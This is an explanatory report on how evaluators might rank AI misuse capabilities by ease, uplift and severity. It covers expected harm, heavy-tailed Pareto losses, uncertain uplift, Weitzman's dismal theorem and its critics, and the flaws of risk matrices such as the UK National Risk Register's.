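# How to rank AI misuse capabilities by ease, uplift and severity when harms are heavy-tailed

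## What is being ranked, and the terms used

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The forms that most concern governments and AI developers are fraud, intrusion into computer networks, covert manipulation of opinion, and the pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers of the most capable models and the public institutes that test them try to find out how much a model would help with each, and then to restrict the help that matters most.

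Somebody has to decide which misuse capabilities to study and guard against first, because nobody can tackle them all at once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments measuring how much a model helps people with a harmful task can take months to plan, run and analyse. New models arrive far more often than that. Safeguards also have drawbacks, since a filter that stops a criminal will also stop some students and security researchers.

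Suppose an evaluator has time to assess only one of two AI capabilities. One makes fraud slightly easier for thousands of people and will almost certainly lead to some extra harm. The other is a weapons capability that slightly raises the tiny chance of somebody killing a very large number of people, but will very likely never lead to any harm. The fraud capability ranks higher by ease, and the weapons capability ranks higher by size of harm. Before comparing them, the evaluator needs to define what is being ranked.

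### Capabilities, scenarios and two kinds of risk

A misuse capability is something an AI system can do that helps a person cause deliberate harm, such as writing fluent, personal messages in a language the user does not speak. The capability harms nobody until someone uses it, and a misuse scenario describes who does so and in what circumstances. For example, a small gang might use such messages to get mid-sized companies to pay false invoices. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build each cybercrime scenario from an actor, a target and a "vector", the sequence of events that turns a threat into harm. They grade actors on a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, and drop combinations they consider unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

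The total risk of a scenario is the harm expected from it over a given period, whatever tools the attackers use. The added risk is the part of that harm that would not occur if the attackers had no AI, or lacked the model under review. Invoice fraud was common before language models existed, so its total risk may be large even if a new model adds little to it. A capability that looks alarming in a laboratory can also add no risk in practice if the attackers' main obstacle is something else, such as getting the money out of the bank.

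Developers mostly measure capabilities. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that capabilities are only the source of risk and that these frameworks don't measure the risk itself. They add that a capability that falls below the level of concern when tested alone may rise above it when combined with another. If a scenario needs two capabilities, a ranked list of capabilities must either count the same harm twice or use some rule to divide it between them. Ranking scenarios instead avoids this problem, but makes it less clear which capabilities a developer should restrict.

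### Risk in three parts

The US Department of Homeland Security set out official definitions for risks of this kind in its *Risk Lexicon*. DHS (2010) defines risk as the "potential for an unwanted outcome", which depends on how likely the outcome is and what follows from it. For deliberate attacks the likelihood splits in two, giving three components in all:

- **Threat** is any person, entity, action or event with the potential to do harm. In calculations it means the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, which takes in both intent and ability.
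- **Vulnerability** is a feature that leaves a target open to exploitation. The common measure is the likelihood that an attack succeeds once somebody attempts it.
- **Consequence** is the effect of the event. DHS distinguishes human, economic, psychological and "mission" consequences, the last being damage to an organisation's ability to do its job.

In the invoice case, the gang's decision to target a hospital's accounts office is part of the threat, the office's habit of paying invoices without checking by phone is the vulnerability, and the lost money is the consequence.

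Multiplying the three gives expected harm, the average amount of harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × mean harm per success

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, likewise defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Two examples with invented figures show how this definition applies to the evaluator's choice. If 10,000 fraudsters each make 100 attempts a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the mean loss per success is $1,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An AI system that raises the number of attempts by a fifth adds $2 million a year. If there is one serious attempt per decade at an attack that would kill 100,000 people, with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. An AI system that raises the chance of success by half adds five deaths a year.

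Ranking financial losses against deaths requires a common unit. One convention is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At $5 million, the figure DHS uses to illustrate the idea, five expected deaths are equivalent to $25 million, and the weapons capability ranks first. But if the chance of success started at one in 20,000, the same proportional increase would add only a quarter of an expected death, or $1.25 million, and fraud would rank first. We can't use the historical record to choose between the two starting probabilities, because at one attempt per decade, a century without a success is almost certain under either.

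The conversion also gives no extra weight to deaths that happen all at once, and whether it should is a question of values. A decision-maker who cares mainly about disasters may prefer the exceedance probability, which is the chance that at least one event in a period does more than a stated amount of harm. In the invented weapons case, the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people in a given year rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000.

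### Uplift and who receives it

Uplift is the difference between an attacker's prospects with AI and the same attacker's prospects without it. It can affect any of the three terms in the formula.

| Route | What rises | DHS component | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume uplift | Attempts per year | Threat | A fraudster contacts ten times as many people |
| Success uplift | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Vulnerability | The messages deceive a larger share of those who read them |
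| Severity uplift | Mean harm per success | Consequence | The fraudster moves from private savers to company accounts |

In their cybercrime models, Murray and colleagues call success uplift "efficacy uplift" and define it as the expected chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Their "target uplift", a form of severity uplift, is the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. Because the terms multiply, a 50 percent rise in each of the three more than triples the expected harm. The terms also affect one another. Better odds may draw in more attackers, and a gang that moves up to richer companies may succeed less often.

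Volume is hard to bound. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats the extra attempts that AI makes possible as a fraction of existing attempts, but warns that this may be too low. If AI systems ran attacks without human operators, one person could launch orders of magnitude more attempts, and the number of willing people would no longer limit the volume.

Novice uplift helps people with little skill do harm that skilled people can already do, while expert uplift helps skilled people do something worse than they could before. When a novice learns to run a common fraud, many people can already do it, and the damage depends mainly on how many others do the same. An expert who gets past the obstacle to a far more destructive project increases the largest possible harm, even if only a handful of people in the world could do the same. Some developers write their thresholds around novices.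 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose threshold for mass-casualty weapons is "material uplift" to a person without expertise, and criticizes the developer for never specifying how much uplift is material.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues read this as a sign that the system has made an incapable person into a viable threat, and reserve their highest level of scrutiny for it. The ratio allows comparison between studies that score performance on different scales, but it is a poor guide to priorities on its own. A tenfold rise in the success rate from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds far fewer successes per attempt than a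 twofold rise from 10 to 20 percent. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, so it can be infinite for a petty fraud as well as for a massacre. And an infinite ratio in an experiment may only reflect a small sample, since thirty unaided novices could all fail even if novices in general succeed a few percent of the time.

Novice uplift can lower the average success rate while increasing harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models AI as drawing less skilled attackers to the most demanding intrusions, where most of them fail. Suppose experts make 100 attempts and succeed in 20. AI then leads novices to make 100 more attempts, and two succeed. There are two more victims, but the average success rate falls from 20 to 11 percent, so an analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that AI had made attackers less capable.

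### Compared with what?

The baseline is the level of risk without AI, or without the model in question, and an estimate of added risk can't be interpreted unless its author states which. A model that writes convincing scam messages in Finnish adds much more risk compared with a search engine than with a rival model that already does it, where it adds none. Vaccaro and colleagues compare against documents, search engines and software that anyone can already get. In the cybercrime models, Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. DHS uses "baseline risk" to mean the current level of risk with existing protective measures in place, which includes the risk from any AI that attackers already have.

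The choice matters in practice because models are released in succession. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other available models as a way to assess the added risk of one release, but not as the only test. If each of six successive models adds 10 percent to the risk left by its predecessor, no single increase looks alarming, but the final risk is 77 percent above the starting level. The release condition, meaning how a developer makes a model available, also matters. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts itself but cannot recall open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines, so it cannot undo an open release that was based on a misjudged comparison.

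### Why the easy harms are seldom the worst

Ease of accomplishment is how little skill, money, time and luck an attacker needs to carry out a misuse. Sending a fraudulent text message is far easier than disabling a large power station. Severity is the harm one successful event causes, measured in a stated unit, for example $1,000 for a fraud or 100,000 deaths for an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

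More severe harms tend to be harder to cause. The worst usually require several steps that must all succeed, and the probabilities multiply. If each of six steps succeeds half the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 1.6 percent of the time. The most valuable targets also tend to have the best defences. And a harm that was both catastrophic and easy would probably have happened often enough by now to provoke countermeasures. AI could weaken this link between severity and difficulty. If a model raises one step's chance of success from 10 to 90 percent, the whole attempt becomes nine times as likely to succeed, whereas help with a step that already succeeds 95 percent of the time changes almost nothing. The current ease of a misuse is therefore a poor guide to how much AI adds to it.

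DHS notes that the probability of a deliberate act may depend on its consequences, so an analyst cannot safely estimate likelihood and severity separately. For example, a terrorist may pick a target because the harm would be great. DHS also describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a new barrier by moving to a different target, time or method. A developer's restriction can therefore prevent less harm than the misuse it blocks would have caused.

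A common tool for ranking risks is the risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority rating to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. It might rate both a likely but minor fraud and a very unlikely but catastrophic attack "medium". How misleading that shared rating is depends on how severity is distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are common enough to dominate the total. If 99 network breaches cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $900 million, that one breach accounts for about 90% of the loss, and an analyst who had seen only the other 99 would underestimate the average by a factor of about ten.

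### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms of the formula. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and other capability evaluations measure what a model can do, but provide no direct evidence about attackers. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model, usually without checking what a motivated person could have achieved with ordinary web search. Uplift studies make that comparison by giving a task to people with and without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose adding a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the human contributes anything. Since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, uplift studies use harmless stand-in tasks, and their results apply to real attacks only as far as the tasks resemble them.

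Records of past attacks and reports of AI misuse help analysts estimate how often people attempt harm and how much damage they do, but mainly for common harms. For rare ones, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from specialists. A Delphi study does this in repeated rounds, so that participants can revise their figures after seeing or discussing those of others. Quantitative risk models combine the records and judgements into an estimate of expected harm. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a range as well as a best guess, then draw from those ranges in thousands of simulations to produce a spread of possible losses.

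## How heavy tails and uncertain uplift change a ranking

The Pareto distribution is the simplest common model of a heavy tail. It has two parameters: a minimum harm, m, and the tail exponent, α, which sets how quickly larger events become rarer. The chance that one successful attack does more than x of harm is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, where x is at least m

If each success costs at least $1 million and α is 3, one success in 1,000 costs more than $10 million. If α is 1, one in ten costs more than $10 million, and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion.

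The mean harm per success, for any α above 1, is

mean = α × m / (α − 1)

The mean is 1.5 times the minimum when α is 3, three times when α is 1.5, 11 times when α is 1.1 and 51 times when α is 1.02. It grows without bound as α approaches 1 from above. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) attributes the failure of some standard approximations for total losses to this growth.

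When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Suppose we sort events into bands, each covering harms ten times larger than the last. If α is exactly 1, an event is a tenth as likely to fall into each successive band but does ten times as much harm there, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. There is no largest band, so the sum is infinite. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before it.

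Real losses are finite, since there is only so much money to lose. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit the data better, and cite estimates of α below 1 for several kinds of loss, including cyber incidents. An analyst can make the mean finite by capping harm at a stated maximum or by tapering, which *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes as attaching a lighter tail to the far end of the distribution. Chen and Wang warn that the results may then depend on the correction used, or even be misleading.

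### Why past averages mislead

The average of a set of past losses is always finite, so it can't show that the underlying mean is infinite. When α is just above 1, the mean exists, but past losses are a poor guide to it. If α is 1.1, for example, about 93 percent of events fall below the mean. Half of the mean comes from the one event in 2,000 that exceeds 1,000 times the minimum loss, and an analyst with a few hundred records has probably never seen such an event.

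Adding records makes the average more accurate, but slowly. To halve its typical error, an analyst needs four times as many events if α is 3, eight times as many if it is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many if it is 1.1. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the same problem with wars. In its fitted model, 96 percent of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below the mean. It advises estimating α first and calculating the mean from that, which gives a smaller error than averaging the losses.

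The estimate of α is still uncertain. If the true value is 1.1 and the analyst has 100 events, the standard error is about 0.11. The analyst can't distinguish 1.1 from 1.02, where the mean is nearly five times as high, or from 0.95, where it is infinite.

### Three invented capabilities

Suppose an evaluator must rank three misuse capabilities. Capability A helps with small frauds, B with intrusions into company networks, and C with a very rare kind of attack that does at least $1 billion of damage. All the figures below are invented. Uplift here multiplies the number of successes but does not change the harm per success.

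| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes a year without AI | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.015 |
| Minimum harm | $10,000 | $0.5 million | $1 billion |
| Tail exponent α | 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Mean harm per success | $15,000 | $1.5 million | $11 billion |
| Uplift | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Added successes a year | 50,000 | 500 | 0.03 |
| Added expected harm a year | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.33 billion |

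A and B tie for first place and C comes last. If C's exponent α falls from 1.1 to 1.02 and nothing else changes, its mean harm per success rises to $51 billion, its added expected harm rises to $1.53 billion a year, and it moves from last to first. It overtakes the other two when α falls to about 1.04. Nobody could determine the exponent by collecting data on C, because even with AI these attacks succeed only about once in 22 years, so observing 100 of them would take more than 2,000 years.

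Ranking the capabilities by how many disasters above $1 billion they add gives a steadier answer. A adds practically none, B adds about 0.006 a year, and C adds 0.03 a year. C ranks first at either exponent because each of its successes costs at least $1 billion.

This steadiness depends on the $1 billion threshold, though. If the evaluator counts all events above $20,000, A comes first. B takes the lead at a threshold of about $46,000, and C at about $330 million. If one capability led at every threshold, anybody who prefers less harm to more would rank it first, and the evaluator could stop there. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and Chen and Wang note that the comparison works even for losses with infinite means. Here the curves cross, so the evaluator has to choose a criterion.

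The example also leaves out severity uplift, which matters more when the tail is heavy. If AI lowered A's exponent from 3 to 2.9, the mean fraud would cost about 2 percent more, whereas lowering C's exponent by the same amount, from 1.1 to 1, would make its mean infinite. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, reports signs that the worst incidents are getting worse. It also warns that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could cause many losses at once. The table would miss this risk because it treats successes as separate events.

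The figures also depend on which harms an evaluator counts. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. An evaluator who counts only direct damage for C but all the knock-on costs for B can't fairly compare the two.

### Choosing a criterion

Ranking by the mean treats every dollar of expected harm alike, whether it comes from 50,000 small frauds or one disaster. This suits an institution that deals with many independent risks over a long period, because its losses will tend to average out. With C, they may not average out for thousands of years. Ranking by the mean also requires estimating the whole tail, including the part nobody has observed, and it can't rank two capabilities whose means are both infinite.

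People do not decide by the mean when the tail is extreme. The St. Petersburg game pays $2 if a coin first lands tails on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite, but Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

An evaluator who ranks by exceedance probability needs to know only how often harm passes a chosen threshold. This is easier to estimate than the mean, but it ignores how far past the threshold an event goes. If the threshold is $1 billion, an attack costing $1.1 billion counts the same as one costing $1 trillion, and a capability that causes only $900 million losses scores zero, however many it causes. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and as the example showed, moving it can change the ranking.

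Banks and insurers use two related measures. Value at risk is the level that annual losses stay at or below in a given share of years, say 95 percent. Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the years when losses exceed that level. Value at risk is finite for any Pareto distribution, but it can miss a rare disaster. C's attacks succeed in fewer than 5 percent of years even with AI, so C's 95 percent value at risk is zero with or without AI.

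Conditional value at risk does reflect AI's effect on C. In the worst 1 percent of years, C's average harm rises from about $16 billion without AI to about $43 billion with it.

| What AI adds | A | B | C, α = 1.1 | C, α = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm a year | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.33 billion | $1.53 billion |
| Events above $1 billion a year | About 0 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
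| Average harm in the worst 1 percent of years | $0.75 billion | About $2 billion | About $27 billion | About $147 billion |

Using conditional value at risk assumes that bad years matter more than ordinary ones, and requires choosing what share of years counts as bad. If that share is 100 percent, the measure equals the mean. It depends on the far tail as much as the mean does (see the last two columns), and it is also infinite when α is 1 or less.

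Chen and Wang report that, for independent Pareto losses with the same exponent of 1 or less, the value at risk of the combined loss is at least as large as the sum of the separate values at risk. An evaluator who scores capabilities with such losses one by one and adds the scores may therefore understate their combined risk.

Minimax regret compares options without using probabilities. For each possible state of the world, the evaluator works out an option's regret, which is how much worse it would be than the best available option, and then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the evaluator can restrict only one capability, a restriction removes all its added harm, and C's exponent is either 1.1 or 1.02. If the exponent is 1.02, restricting A or B leaves $0.78 billion a year more harm than restricting C. If it is 1.1, restricting C leaves $0.42 billion a year more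 harm than the best choice. The rule therefore picks C. An evaluator who used mean harm instead would pick C only if they gave the lower exponent at least a 35 percent chance.

The weakness of minimax regret is that its ranking depends on which possibilities and capabilities are included. Adding the possibility that α is 1, with no cap on harm, makes the regret from ignoring C infinite, however implausible that possibility is. Adding another capability can also reverse the order of those already being ranked.

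### When the uplift is uncertain

So far the uplift has been a known number. An evaluator may instead have a best guess of 1.2, meaning 20 percent more successes, but accept that the true value could be several times higher. This uncertainty is commonly expressed as a lognormal distribution, in which the uplift is as likely to be below half the median as above twice the median. A parameter called sigma sets the spread. With a median of 1.2 and a sigma of 1, the middle 90 percent of the distribution runs from about 0.23 to 6.2.

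The mean of a lognormal factor is its median times exp(sigma² / 2), which here is 1.2 × 1.65, or about 1.98. The median uplift adds 20 percent to the harm, and the mean uplift adds 98 percent, about five times as much. High values pull the mean above the median because the factor has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero.

Suppose two capabilities each cause $1.5 billion of harm a year without AI. A good study shows that the uplift for the first is 1.2. For the second, 1.2 is only the median of the distribution just described. An evaluator asked for a best guess would give an uplift of 1.2 for both, but AI adds $0.3 billion of harm a year through the first and an expected $1.47 billion through the second.

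The size of this effect depends heavily on sigma. The mean added risk is less than twice the median if sigma is 0.5, and about 13 times the median if sigma is 1.5. Few evaluators could justify choosing one of these values over another, and the less they know about a capability, the larger its sigma and the higher it will rank. The lognormal also implies a 43 percent chance that AI reduces the number of successes. Bad advice can ruin an attack, but 43 percent seems high. Counting every factor below 1 as no uplift raises the mean added risk further, to 117 percent of the baseline.

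This uncertainty can be a reason to gather evidence before choosing. Suppose the evaluator can restrict either capability A, which adds a known $0.75 billion in harm a year, or the uncertain one, but not both. The uncertain one ranks first because it adds $1.47 billion on average, but there is a 59 percent chance that it adds less than A. An evaluator who could learn the true uplift before choosing would prevent about $2.14 billion a year on average, so that knowledge is worth about $0.67 billion a year.

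However, if the study takes three months and the evaluator restricts nothing in the meantime, the delay adds about $0.37 billion in expected harm. The evaluator can avoid this by provisionally restricting the uncertain capability while the study runs, provided the restriction is easy to lift. An open-weight release is irreversible, so the study should come before it.

Evidence has no value if no plausible result would change the decision, and little if it arrives too late. Getting evidence in time is difficult for AI. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task AI agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, and argue that models built on past losses will always lag behind. The value of evidence also depends on which unknown the evaluator studies. A study with volunteers might reduce the uncertainty about C's uplift within months, but no comparable study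 would do so for its tail exponent.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that extreme tails can dominate a decision comes from climate economics, where heavy tails are usually called "fat". In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) combined a statistical argument with one about how people value losses, and called the result the dismal theorem.

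Suppose future losses follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but its width is unknown. An analyst estimates the width from observations and then averages over all the widths still possible. The widest curves account for most of the extreme outcomes, and the averaging turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law like those of a Pareto distribution. The exponent in Weitzman's model is n + k, where n is the number of observations and k represents the strength of prior knowledge. More evidence makes extreme outcomes less likely, but no finite amount makes the tails thin.

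The other half concerns welfare. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and in the utility function that economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. As Weitzman's disasters get worse, their probability falls as a power law while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, which eventually more than offsets the falling probability. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up nearly everything today to secure that unit.

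Weitzman kept the expected value finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. In his theorem, the expected value grows without limit as this "survival value" increases, however much data there is. In one of his examples, the survival value is 1,000 times annual consumption and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 1 in 200, so society should be willing to pay about 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. With a survival value of 100 times annual consumption, the same formula gives 33 percent. The answer therefore depends heavily on the survival value, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

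The argument affects ranking because the tail is fattest where people know least. Weitzman used this idea to compare climate change with other possible catastrophes. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to be fairly sure that a huge impact is unlikely. He thought natural selection gave some reason to doubt that artificial genes from genetically modified crops would spread out of control. He saw neither kind of reassurance for climate change and ranked it first, though he conceded that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

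The same reasoning, applied to misuse, would rank a new kind of weapons attack above fraud. Fraud has a long record, and each case can cost victims no more than they own, whereas a new kind of attack has no record and no obvious limit on its harm except the number of people it could reach.

### Bounded harms, assumed tails and tiny probabilities

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) objected that in a disaster, the value of an extra unit of consumption may become very large but not infinite. If that value has an upper limit, the expected benefit of preventing disaster is finite however fat the tail.

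He then compared a fat-tailed Pareto distribution of future warming with a thin-tailed exponential one, choosing both so that the chance of at least 4.5°C was about 10 percent. The chance of at least 20°C was 1.7 percent under the Pareto distribution and 0.0045 percent under the exponential. In his central case, the thin-tailed distribution justified more spending if the value of an extra unit stopped rising at any point below nearly 10°C. It gives moderately bad outcomes a higher probability, and these matter more when the weight given to the worst outcomes is limited. If the value kept rising to about 15°C, the fat-tailed distribution justified more spending.

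Weitzman had anticipated the objection. He replied that a bound removes the infinity but leaves a very large number whose size depends on where the analyst sets the bound. In his view, only solid prior knowledge that total damage is limited avoids this problem. Capping C's harm shows how far each side is right. The figures are C's added expected harm in billions of dollars a year, with any event above the cap counted as equal to it.

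| Cap on the harm from one event | α = 1.1 | α = 1.02 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| $100 trillion | 0.24 | 0.34 | 3.09 |
| None | 0.33 | 1.53 | Infinite |

A and B each add $0.75 billion, and either cap leaves that practically unchanged. With a cap of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, C stays in last place even when α is 1.02, so its earlier jump to first place came from losses above that cap. That supports Pindyck. But when α is 0.7, C is last under the lower cap and first by a wide margin under the higher one, so the ranking depends on the cap, as Weitzman complained. An evaluator who believes α is above 1 can set a generous cap and worry little about its exact size, but one who thinks α may be well below 1 has to justify the cap they choose.

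Another objection is that assuming a heavy tail can justify anything. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagined that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in a number with a million zeros. Pindyck added that catastrophes compete for the same money. If there were 12 of them, and society would pay 10 percent of its output to avoid each one taken alone, the total would be 120 percent of output. An evaluator who needs to choose between catastrophes can't rank them with a method that justifies spending almost any amount to prevent each one.

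Nordhaus suggested a practical check, which is to repeat the analysis with ever rarer and larger events included and see whether the answer settles. If the tail makes little difference, it is irrelevant. If the tail matters but the answer converges, he calls this weak tail dominance, and if the answer never converges, strong tail dominance. A passes the check easily. C converges slowly at 1.1 and does not converge at 0.7 without a cap. Nordhaus had concluded in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), that the conditions for strong dominance are limited and exclude a wide range of uncertain situations.

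He also noted that the theorem describes how bad the outcomes are, not what a policy does about them. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts do not affect the choice of policy. Likewise, C's place in the ranking should reflect only the harm that a restriction would prevent, which may be small if attackers can switch to a rival model.

The last objection is that nobody can estimate tiny probabilities reliably. Weitzman based his figures for extreme warming on 22 studies, averaging their 95th percentiles. Nordhaus showed that this can badly overstate the tail. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, averaging their 95th percentiles gives both studies equal weight, and the resulting range is more than ten times too wide. An evaluator who averages several specialists' worst cases may make the same mistake.

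Weitzman called his figures "wildly uncertain" but argued that this was no reason to treat them as zero, and that vaguer probabilities in the tail should worry a cautious person more. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version. The basic idea survives the criticism, because an analyst who cuts off the tail for convenience may discard most of the expected harm. But this doesn't justify ranking a capability first just because somebody can imagine unlimited harm from it.

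When the tail of the losses can't be estimated reliably, evaluators could rank capabilities by something easier to monitor. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that causes no loss until a control parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, crosses a threshold, after which the loss jumps. He argues that in this model the chance of an extreme loss is practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. If so, evaluators could rank capabilities by the chance of a crossing without estimating the tail.

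The paper is a short theoretical exercise without data, and its equations conflict. The main theorem requires that the extra distance past the threshold needed for a larger loss shrink to zero as the loss grows, while a later formula makes that distance increase. Under the later formula, a crossing may cause only a modest loss, and the tail depends on how far past the threshold the parameter is likely to go. In either case, the chance of an extreme loss cannot exceed the chance of a crossing, but two capabilities with the same upper limit could still differ enormously in the harm they do.

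## Risk matrices and how well they rank

Every criterion in the previous section needs numbers that few evaluators have. A risk matrix needs only a likelihood band and a severity band for each risk, which place it in a cell of the grid. Hospitals, armed forces, water companies and governments use risk matrices, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether the matrices improve decisions.

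### Building a national matrix

The UK government publishes a risk matrix in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), appeared in July 2026. It covers 95 risks, from floods to terrorist attacks, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). In the matrix, likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens at least once in five years, or in two years for malicious scenarios, because malicious threats change faster.

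The table shows the bands. The deaths and costs are example indicators from the previous edition, *National Risk Register 2025* (UK government, 2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
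| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine the results into one impact score. For malicious risks, they combine the attackers' intent and capability with the target's vulnerability into one likelihood.

Each risk appears as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. In a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explain that this stops them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. But if severity is heavy-tailed, the excluded extremes may account for most of the expected harm.

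The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, which it assesses separately, so AI has no cell of its own in the matrix. Instead, the officials responsible for each acute risk are asked to show how AI affects that risk. Uplift therefore changes the matrix only if it moves an existing risk into another cell.

### Turning cells into priorities

Some matrices assign each cell a rating. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers one English county, uses the national likelihood bands and four ratings, from low to critical. Other organisations multiply the two scores. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores only show order. A score of 4 does not mean twice as much as a score of 2, so their product has no clear meaning. He lists several ways to number five bands, such as 1 to 5, 0 to 4, or doubling from 1 to 16.

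When a risk matrix multiplies likelihood by impact, the numbers assigned to the bands can determine which risk ranks higher. For example, a rare catastrophe might fall in the lowest of five likelihood bands and the highest of five impact bands, while a lesser event falls in the third likelihood band and the second impact band. If the bands are numbered 1 to 5, the catastrophe scores 5 and the lesser event 6. If they are numbered 0 to 4, the scores are 0 and 2. If the numbers double with each band (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the catastrophe ranks higher, with a score of 16 against 8.

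The ranking also depends on how scores for different kinds of harm are combined. *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (UK government), an older edition, averages five scores to get the overall impact. The 2026 guide instead describes impact as driven by the most severe consequences. Suppose an attack scores 5 for deaths and 1 on four other dimensions, while a power cut scores 3 on all five. The power cut ranks higher by the mean (3 to 1.8), but the attack ranks higher by the worst score (5 to 3).

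### Ties and reversed rankings

Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. To see why, suppose a two-by-two grid has likelihood and severity each running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, and risk is likelihood times severity. Risks run from 0.25 to 1 in the high cell, from 0 to 0.25 in the low cell, and from 0 to 0.5 in the two medium cells. Because the medium range overlaps the other two, only a comparison between the high cell and the low cell is sure to be right. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, one pair in eight falls into those two cells.

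Two risks in the same cell rank equally, however much they differ. Cox calls this range compression. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists three new entries in the 2026 register: cyber-attacks on data centres, on water systems and on the police. All three have a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a moderate impact. If deaths alone set the impact score, risks in that cell could range from a 5 percent chance of 41 deaths (about two expected deaths) to a 25 percent chance of 200 deaths (50 expected deaths).

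A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells an example of Cox's based on a military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the larger spill gets the higher rating. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. Petty fraud resembles the small leak, because a top frequency band does not distinguish dozens of frauds from thousands.

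Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example, in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. Let the constant be 0.75, and use the same two-by-two grid:

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Rating |
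|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
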